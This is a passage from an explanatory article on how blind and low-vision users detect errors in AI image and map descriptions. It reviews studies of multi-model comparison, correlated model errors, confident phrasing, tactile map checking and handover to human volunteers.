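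Fifteen people tested the prototype. Nine were totally blind, six had some light perception, and all had used AI descriptions before. The researchers chose nine difficult photos, including a map full of numbers, a badly photographed medicine and an outfit that might not match. Each participant judged three photos from a single description, three from a plain list of all nine descriptions of the photo, and three from the summary together with the merged description. They had up to four minutes per photo to point out anything that seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. They then rated how reliable the description seemed, from 1 to 7.

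| | Single description | List of nine | Summary and merged description |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims flagged per photo | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Correct flags in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Correct share of these flags | 78% | 80% | 88% |

The researchers checked the flagged claims against the photos and counted a flag as correct if the claim was false or if the photo did not show whether it was true. The last three rows leave out flagged opinions and a few irrelevant comments. Participants identified only seven false claims in 45 attempts with single descriptions, compared with 63 when they had the summary.

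### Better judgement or more suspicion?

The fall in perceived reliability could mean that participants had become better judges or that they had become suspicious of everything. The flags support the first explanation, because correct flags rose about fivefold while false alarms rose less than threefold. If participants had started doubting claims at random, false alarms should have made up a larger share of their flags, but they did not. The rise from 78% to 88% in the share of flags that were correct is less certain, because the 78% is based on only 23 flags.

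However, Chen and colleagues did not count the errors that participants missed. Someone who correctly flags two claims may have found every error or only two out of ten. Nine descriptions also contain more claims than one, and probably more errors. If Gemini misreads a number in one of its three responses, the mistake can appear in the merged description, where a participant may catch it. A participant who hears only a single description from GPT-4o would not hear that mistake. Some of the fivefold rise may therefore come from errors that the display added. A fairer test would measure how many of the errors in one description participants catch with and without the other eight.

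The drop in ratings was probably in the right direction for these photos. Before the study, participants rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56 out of 7. They rated single descriptions of deliberately difficult photos higher, at 5.78, which suggests that fluent descriptions made them less cautious than usual. We can't tell whether the lower rating of 3.93 was about right or too low, because the paper doesn't report how accurate the descriptions were overall.

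We also don't know how the summary would affect trust in descriptions of easy photos. Models choose different details and words even when they are all right, so a summary of their differences could make a good description sound doubtful. Participants were also looking for faults because the researchers had asked them to. At home, a person who wants to know what is in a tin may listen only to the list of agreements.

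Finally, people may still act on a flagged claim. To illustrate a change in reliance with invented numbers, suppose that some descriptions contain 100 claims, 80 right and 20 wrong, and that the models disagree about 16 of the right claims and 12 of the wrong ones.

| What the user acts on | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share that is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every claim | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Half the claims, chosen at random | 40 | 10 | 20% |
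| Only claims without disagreement | 64 | 8 | 11% |

A user who becomes more suspicious of all claims might act on only half of them. She would lose 40 correct claims, and the ones she still acted on would be no more reliable than before. If she instead used the disagreements to decide which claims to act on, she would lose 16 correct claims and nearly halve her risk of error. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people can use disagreements in this way, but their study did not measure whether they would do so.

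She could also recover some of the 16 correct claims by settling the disagreements herself. One participant heard that one model had described a medicine bottle as square and another as round, and pointed out that he could tell its shape by holding it. The summary would help most with disagreements of this kind. If the models read the dose differently, he could learn from the summary that they disagreed, but he couldn't check by touch which reading was right.

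### Errors that all the models share

The eight undisputed wrong claims in the example are particularly dangerous because the summary would list them as agreements. Different models often make the same mistakes, yet one participant felt "pretty secure" about anything on which all the models agreed.

On one set of tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure for legal questions, where the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the other models outvoted it on many of them.

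The three model families in the prototype also share errors when they forecast events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. All of these results come from text questions. With photos, three models may well misread a blurred number in three different ways, but they are more likely to share a plausible error, such as reporting a pedestrian signal that isn't there.

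Repeating a question to the same model adds even less evidence, although one blind Be My AI user in a study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues became more confident about colours when repeated answers matched. The prototype's nine responses therefore provide less evidence than nine independent opinions would.

One version of the merged description showed agreement as percentages, so a table top that five of the nine responses called marble became "marble (56%)". The percentage is only the share of responses, but a listener could easily take it to mean a 56% chance that the top is marble. If all nine responses contained the same invented signal, the tool would give it 100%.

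The prototype could also name the models that supported a claim, as in "3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini". This takes longer to hear, but it shows when most of the support comes from repeated answers by one model. Five participants liked this version best, and four preferred percentages. Another four wanted no support information because the description flowed better without it. Only two chose verbal labels such as "moderately supported", which others found ambiguous or confusing.

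### What listeners take as a warning

When participants had several descriptions, inconsistency was the reason for 97 of the 101 flags with the list and 112 of the 118 with the summary. Looking for inconsistencies catches errors, but it can also make people doubt a true detail that only some of the models mentioned. The study's map showed how many Americans have ancestors from each European country, and the models had to describe ten of its numbers, so they picked different countries. One participant flagged the correct information about Romania because some models had left it out.

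Another participant wanted to know about the axes of a graph, but only one description mentioned them, and the participant wasn't sure whether to believe it. The detail a user most needs may appear in only one model's description. The summary lists such details separately from disagreements, but listeners can still take them as doubtful. A tool could query the other models about Romania before marking the Romanian figure as uncertain.

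Participants who saw only one description had to judge it by its style. Of their 24 flags, 13 were for missing detail, five were for tentative wording and four were based on experience of what AI tends to get wrong. A user can fairly object when a description of a medicine omits the dose, but that description may still be correct, and a fuller one may give the wrong dose. Steyvers and colleagues' participants similarly gave longer explanations more credit. A model that fills gaps with guesses can therefore seem more reliable than one that leaves the gaps unfilled.

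Tentative wording misled people in a similar way. One woman found a description of a graph very reliable because it never used phrases such as "perhaps" or "there may be", but according to Chen and colleagues, that graph was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. Another description was tentative about a correct detail, that a trading card "appears to be" a baseball card, but stated as fact that the player is from the Phillies. The photo's reference caption names a player from the Padres, so the team was apparently wrong.

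Earlier research cited by *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that a confident tone can raise trust even in wrong answers. *VisionTrap* (2025) counted words in the explanations models gave for their answers to unanswerable questions about images. "Is" appeared 2,033 times, while "could" appeared 166 times and "likely" 123 times. This comparison exaggerates the models' confidence, because "is" is common in almost any English text, and "suggests" (222) appeared more often than "shows" (142). Still, listeners can't treat a missing hedge as a sign of accuracy unless the developer has made sure that the model hedges where it is likely to be wrong.

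### Doubt in the voice

Spoken hedges take time, so a tool might express doubt through its tone of voice instead. Because many blind people listen to audio faster than normal, Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia (2024), in *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions in Assistive Tools*, tested whether listeners would still hear the doubt in sped-up speech. They used recordings of six actors saying short sentences, such as "He is on a new medication", in a confident or a doubtful tone. They asked 151 visually impaired people to rate how confident each speaker sounded, from 1 to 5.

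| Playback speed | Confident recordings | Doubtful recordings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 3.46 | 1.97 |
| 1.5 times | 3.68 | 1.97 |
| 2 times | 3.47 | 2.29 |
| 2.5 times | 3.38 | 2.23 |

Listeners heard doubt less accurately at double speed than at normal speed, though they could still tell the two tones apart. People who usually speed up their audio were better at hearing doubt than people who don't. A group of 170 sighted listeners heard doubt about equally well at both speeds. Akter and colleagues used human voices, and a screen reader's synthetic voice may convey tone less well. Tone can also be only as accurate as the system's estimate of when it is wrong.

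A tool can also slow its speech to draw attention to a doubtful passage. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) tested this with software that turns speech into text and reads the result back. When the playback slowed down only for low-confidence results, people detected errors with 85% accuracy, compared with 76% when everything was slow. Reviewing the results took only 7% longer than at normal speed. But people who dictate a message usually know what they said, so a cue to listen carefully can be enough to catch a mistake. If a tool describing a jar slows down at the word "parsley", a blind user still doesn't know whether the jar contains parsley.

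### What people like and what helps them

In Chen and colleagues' study, participants generally liked the displays that helped them most. Eleven of the 15 ranked the summary first, and participants made the most correct flags when they had it. But the summary always came with the merged description, so we don't know how much each contributed. The plain list was the clearest exception. It led to 69 correct flags, nearly four times as many as the single description, but 13 participants complained that it contained too much to process.

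Participants then tried the prototype on their own images. They used 14 of the 18 images for purposes where a mistake could have serious consequences, including a medicine dose, a dishwasher's controls and the predicted path of a tornado. The extra listening may be acceptable if people reserve comparisons for questions like these, but they would need to recognise which questions those are.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, found a clearer difference between what people liked and what helped them. Twelve people answered quiz questions about invented company documents, using AI answers in which the researchers had planted mistakes. They could open the original documents to check the answers. Coloured highlights marked suspicious sentences, so the study concerns people who read a screen by sight.

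| Display | Correct quiz answers |
|---|---:|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all suspicious sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours plus written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting helped. Participants tended to rank displays that gave more information as more useful, but adding explanations didn't measurably improve accuracy. The study had too few participants to rule out a real benefit. People opened the documents about nine times in 20 tasks when they had explanations, compared with 12 times when they had only the two colours. They may have read the explanations instead of checking the source, although the evidence for this is weak.

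The highlights worked well partly because they were mostly right. The software that chose them had classified 96.5% of sentences correctly. In a later test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels in half of the tasks. People answered 78.6% of the questions correctly in those tasks and 90.0% in the others. The two sets of tasks used different questions, which could explain some of the gap. These readers could at least check the documents, but a blind person with a photo may have no way to check a false warning or reassurance.

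*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) cites 2021 research by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that "cognitive forcing" reduces overreliance. Cognitive forcing makes people think first, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A blind person usually can't form her own opinion of a photo first, as a sighted doctor can with a scan. She could say what she expects, such as beans in the tin, and then compare that with the AI's description. This might help her notice a mismatch, or she might explain it away, as MacLeod and colleagues' participants did with the skateboarder.

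Forcing people to think before they rely on a description also takes effort every time, even when the description is right. Developers who choose features by popularity may therefore drop the ones that prevent the most mistakes.

Even an accurate warning may lose its effect over time. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* also cites controlled studies in which the accuracy people observed often influenced their trust and reliance more than the accuracy or confidence the system stated. Blind users miss so many errors that their own observations are a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose an app marks 20 descriptions as doubtful and ten of them are wrong, but the user discovers only two of the mistakes. She will conclude that nine in ten warnings were false alarms, when only half were, and may reasonably start ignoring them.

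## Which designs give users a way to check?

Blind people worked out most of their checks, such as shaking cans, scanning barcodes and calling relatives, themselves. Developers can also build checks into a tool. A built-in check has to give the user information that does not come from the description, in a form that works without sight, and be quick enough that people will use it.

### A map under the finger

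TouchingSpace, released in September 2026, lets blind people explore a map by touch and ask an AI agent about it. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, its developers, mostly at the University of California, Santa Cruz, describe designing it with a blind person in their seventies who navigates by mental maps. This co-designer had tried Gemini Live on a campus they knew well and "got totally disoriented", because it described whatever was in front of the camera but not how the places fitted together. When the researchers traced the campus layout on the co-designer's palm, the co-designer learned that the mental map they had held for years was wrong.

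The user names an outdoor place, and the software fetches OpenStreetMap data for everything within 400 metres, about five minutes' walk. It gives each place a fixed area on a laptop's trackpad, so the same spot on the pad always stands for the same spot on the map. A hum grows louder as the user's finger approaches a place. When the finger crosses the place's boundary, the pad vibrates and the laptop speaks the name. The map starts with one central place, and the user presses a key to add more in three stages.

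The user can ask the agent a question by holding down another key. The agent runs on a September 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With each question, the software sends the model an image of the map and a list of places with their direction and distance from the user's finger. Because of the list, the model doesn't have to estimate distances from the image, which models do badly.

Before the user study, the researchers asked the agent 393 spoken questions about three of the maps, and it answered 83% correctly. It was right 98% of the time about whether a place was on the map, and at least 95% of the time about direction and distance from the finger, so it must have done worse on other kinds of question. The researchers took the correct answers from the map itself, so if the map puts a café on the wrong corner, an agent that repeats the mistake is marked correct.

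Fourteen blind and low-vision people, aged 23 to 81, then tried TouchingSpace in sessions that averaged two hours. Eight checked one of the agent's answers by touch. One of them heard that a market was to the east, swept a finger east until the laptop named it, and then asked which place "east" was relative to. Ten used the agent to check something they had felt. One felt the gap between two buildings, judged it to be about a block, and asked for the distance in feet.

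The agent's answers about location come from the same map data as the areas on the trackpad. By checking an answer with a finger, a user can therefore find out that the agent misread the map, but not that the map is wrong. To catch a mistake in the map, the user needs to remember the place, visit it or consult another source.

### Where the checks failed

Two participants doubted correct answers. The AI told one that four missing places were to the northwest. The participant swept a finger over one of them but didn't count it, saying, "It's supposed to be up here, but it's not," and afterwards couldn't tell whether the AI had been hiding it. The other misunderstood a correct direction and trusted their memory of walking there instead.

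Memory was a better check for a participant who asked about a shop they had visited. The agent said the shop was online only. The participant knew this was wrong but still trusted the agent, saying that "Google Maps glitches sometimes, or Siri does too". One mistake is a weak reason to distrust a tool in general, but a good reason to be careful the next time the agent says a shop doesn't exist. The 98% score offers little reassurance here because it would not count a shop missing from the map data. An empty spot on the trackpad may mean that there is no shop there, that nobody has added the shop to the map, or that it appears only at a later stage.

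A third participant found that the map of a familiar place was close to what they remembered, then asked, "can I count on this for a place I don't know?" Their test is some evidence of how the agent will perform elsewhere, because it runs on the same model everywhere. It is weaker evidence of the map's accuracy elsewhere, because OpenStreetMap's volunteer editors cover some areas more thoroughly than others. In an unfamiliar place, the participant could still check the agent by finger, but would have no memory to check the map against.

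Users can't check by touch what a place offers, yet 13 of the 14 participants asked about details such as menus, prices and opening hours. The researchers point out that the agent does not mark which of its answers users can check by touch. Participants suggested phoning the place or looking for a second source. But not everyone felt a need to check. One said, "I didn't even consider if I trusted it or not."

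TouchingSpace needs a Mac laptop with a vibrating trackpad, which is much cheaper than a refreshable tactile display costing thousands of dollars. Some people can't feel the vibration well, so a quiet tone accompanies it. The system suits planning at home better than walking, because a cane user would have to let go of the cane to press a key. Participants did not walk the places during the study, so we don't know whether their checks would have prevented wrong turns. When asked afterwards what they remembered, none gave a distance in feet, so a traveller may forget a checked distance before the trip.

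### Feeling for objects in a photo

*ImageExplorer* (Lee, Herskovitz and colleagues, 2022) let users explore photographs by touch before multimodal models were widely available. The user moves a finger across a photo on a phone and hears what is at each point. According to a University of Michigan page advertising ImageExplorer for licensing, a first layer names the main objects and a second names their parts. Audio feedback on progress helps users avoid missing any.

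Exploring a photo by touch can give users a reason to doubt its caption, for example if the caption is "a couple of women walk down a sidewalk" and they find only one person. According to *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), the 2022 study found that exploring by touch made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. That is an improvement only if people still believe correct captions. Anhong Guo, who led the app's development, says in University of Michigan's *New apps for visually impaired users provide virtual labels for controls* that users could make "more informed judgments" of captions' accuracy. This suggests that they didn't doubt everything, although Guo is describing his own team's work.

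The check can work because ImageExplorer combines several recognition models, so one model's mistake may conflict with another's output. The University of Michigan article lists these conflicts among the details that need refinement, but they also alert users to errors. They don't show which model is right, and glare on the photo can mislead all the models. The labels were also coarse, with most tops called "shirts", so a user couldn't have checked whether someone was wearing a blouse. If a developer rebuilt the app today with one multimodal model producing both the caption and the labels, users would learn more about the layout but have less independent evidence.

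Checking by touch also takes effort. *ImageExplorer Deployment* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) notes that touch interfaces may take longer to explore than text and cause a higher mental load. The researchers released the ImageExplorer app publicly and logged its use for 12 months, during which 371 people uploaded 651 images, an average of fewer than two each. Many people probably tried it once or twice without making it a habit.

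Guo's team also made VizLens, which uses a phone's camera to read out the label under the user's finger on a real control panel, such as a microwave's. The user doesn't have to turn a spoken location into a hand movement, which removes one source of error. But the spoken label can still be wrong, and the user may not be able to check it by hand, because many visual features cannot be felt, as Yap, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe.

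### Sources and dates

A tool can also compare a description with map data, as Jain and colleagues suggested for SceneScout, and tell the user where the two conflict. This works for street names, addresses and nearby businesses, but less well for curb cuts, pedestrian signals or a blocked pavement.

When a photo and a map disagree, dates can help the user decide which to trust. If a photo from 2023 shows a bakery and a map entry from last month lists a bank, the bank is the better guess. But the user can't tell from the capture date whether the AI misread the photo.

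These labels take up listening time. TouchingSpace began each answer by stating where the user's finger was, which is useful for directions but not for questions about opening hours. One participant who asked about a business's hours was told they were in an open area, and complained that "it didn't even answer the question". StreetReaderAI gave the photograph's date only when users pressed a key, but few users reported considering the date. A tool could state the date automatically when describing things likely to change, such as roadworks, and provide it on request for everything else.

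### When an accurate description is not enough

These checks test the claims in a description, but a description can also fail by leaving something out. Kim, a blind engineer, and his colleagues studied this problem in October 2026, using descriptions of digital 3D models like those used for 3D printing. In a pilot, 12 sighted people each described models to Kim while he shaped the models in clay. The team turned these descriptions into scripts and added more descriptions with ChatGPT's help, and a sighted researcher checked the additions.

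In the main study, sighted researchers played an AI assistant and read from the scripts to ten blind and low-vision people. The participants asked questions, made clay replicas and then requested one change to each model. The researchers intended the scripts to be free of hallucinations so that they could see what goes wrong even when the description is right.

Six of the ten participants were unsure what change to ask for, because they didn't know whether the model already had features that would clash with it. One wanted to add claws to a dragon but didn't know whether it already had any. Another assumed that a model of the US Supreme Court had writing on it and wanted to ask what it said. Kim and colleagues call this the "use-to-editing gap", in which a description gives someone a good general impression of an object but not enough detail to change it.

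| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is false | A dragon with claws is described as having none |
| Completeness | It leaves out something the user needs | The script did not give the number of polygons on a skull |
| Expression | It is true, but the user can't interpret it correctly | A bus stop is "to the right", but only from the camera car |
| Navigation | The detail is available, but the user never reaches it | Nobody asks about the claws |

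The first and last examples are illustrations, and the bus stop is the same one mentioned earlier. A sighted person who checks descriptions only for false statements would catch just the first kind of failure.

Participants rated their confidence in their understanding of each model from 1 to 7. Only two people chose 7, and each chose it for both of their models. A researcher scored all four of their replicas 1, the lowest score given, both for the individual parts and for how they fitted together. The low scores may partly reflect their skill with clay. Only one researcher scored the replicas, and Kim and colleagues don't base any conclusions on the confidence ratings. Still, these two people felt certain about models they may have badly misunderstood, even though the descriptions they received were accurate.

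A surface that people can search by hand helps them find what a description left out, because they don't need to know what to ask. Seven of TouchingSpace's users found places they had not asked about. One of them had known only five or ten of the 55 places on a map of the area where they worked. Another participant had been waiting until they got home, in a different town, to visit a pharmacy, without realising that there was one five minutes' walk from a centre they already attended.

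### Asking the same model again

Follow-up questions can fill gaps and clear up misunderstandings. Five of Kim and colleagues' participants described a feature in their own words to check whether they had understood it. One asked whether a tail was attached to the back of the animal. The scripts often didn't include an answer, but a multimodal model could have given one.

Kim and colleagues also suggest describing the same feature in two ways, for example by its geometry and by comparing it with an everyday object. They argue that if both descriptions lead the listener to the same conclusion, this is evidence that the description is correct. That is reasonable for their scripts, which had been checked. But if a model misreads a photo, it can describe the same mistake in two ways that agree, so their agreement shows only that the listener has understood the model.

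A simpler follow-up is to ask whether the model is sure. In an invented example, an app gives 100 answers, and 80 are right. When the user questions each one, the app repeats 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, and changes the rest.

| | Originally right | Originally wrong | Share originally right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All answers | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Answers the app repeats | 76 | 15 | 84% |
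| Answers the app changes | 4 | 5 | 44% |

If the AI repeats an answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 80% to 84%. A changed answer is more useful because it warns the user of a possible error, but the new answer may be wrong too.

Users can get better evidence by asking about something they already know. If a woman has put a jar next to a blue mug, she can ask what is beside the jar. A wrong answer suggests the photo is poor or the model is misreading it, but she learns much less from a right answer, because recognising a mug is easier than reading small print.

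### Handing over to a person

Be My AI users can call a sighted volunteer, and users of Aira's AI interpreter can ask for a human. A person on a live call can check almost any claim about what is visible and ask the user to turn an object or move out of the light.

This kind of handover depends on the user asking for help. In the grocery test, participants noticed only about half of the app's mistakes. At that rate, if users called a person only when they suspected a mistake, even a perfect helper would correct only about half of them. Users would do better to call whenever a mistake would be serious, however convincing the answer sounds. The early tests of Google DeepMind's Project Astra avoided this problem by having professionals supervise the AI live, but that takes a person's time even when the AI is right.

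The app should send the volunteer the photo and the user's original question, so that the user doesn't have to explain the task again. It should hold back the AI's answer at first, because the answer could sway the volunteer.

A volunteer who looks at the old photograph used for a street preview can point out that a signal isn't there, but can't tell whether the roadworks have finished, as someone at the destination could. Two of TouchingSpace's participants already contact places before they visit. An agent that gives a restaurant's opening hours could add its phone number, so that the user can easily confirm the hours.

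### Choosing a check

The designs test different claims, so the best one depends on what the user needs to know.

| Design | What it can test | What it misses | Time and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch map | Whether an agent's answer about location matches the map | Errors in the map, menus, opening hours | A Mac laptop, practice and time before the trip |
| Touching a photo | Which objects the software finds, and where | Fine detail and errors the models share | A phone, and longer than hearing a caption |
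| Comparison with map data | Street names, addresses and businesses | Most curb cuts, signals and obstacles | No extra equipment if the software compares them |
| Capture date | Whether a report may be out of date | Misreadings and invented details | A few extra words |
| Follow-up question | Omissions and misunderstandings | Mistakes the model repeats | A few seconds or more per question |
| Live call to a person | Most things the camera can show | Things out of view, and the person's own mistakes | A phone, a connection, a wait and some loss of privacy |

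The man with the jar of sauce would get little help from most of these designs. A map has no information about the sauce, and his fingers can't feel the print. He could ask the app to read out the full ingredient list, which might reveal that its first answer had left out the nuts. If the app misread the word, he would probably need a person to look at the label.
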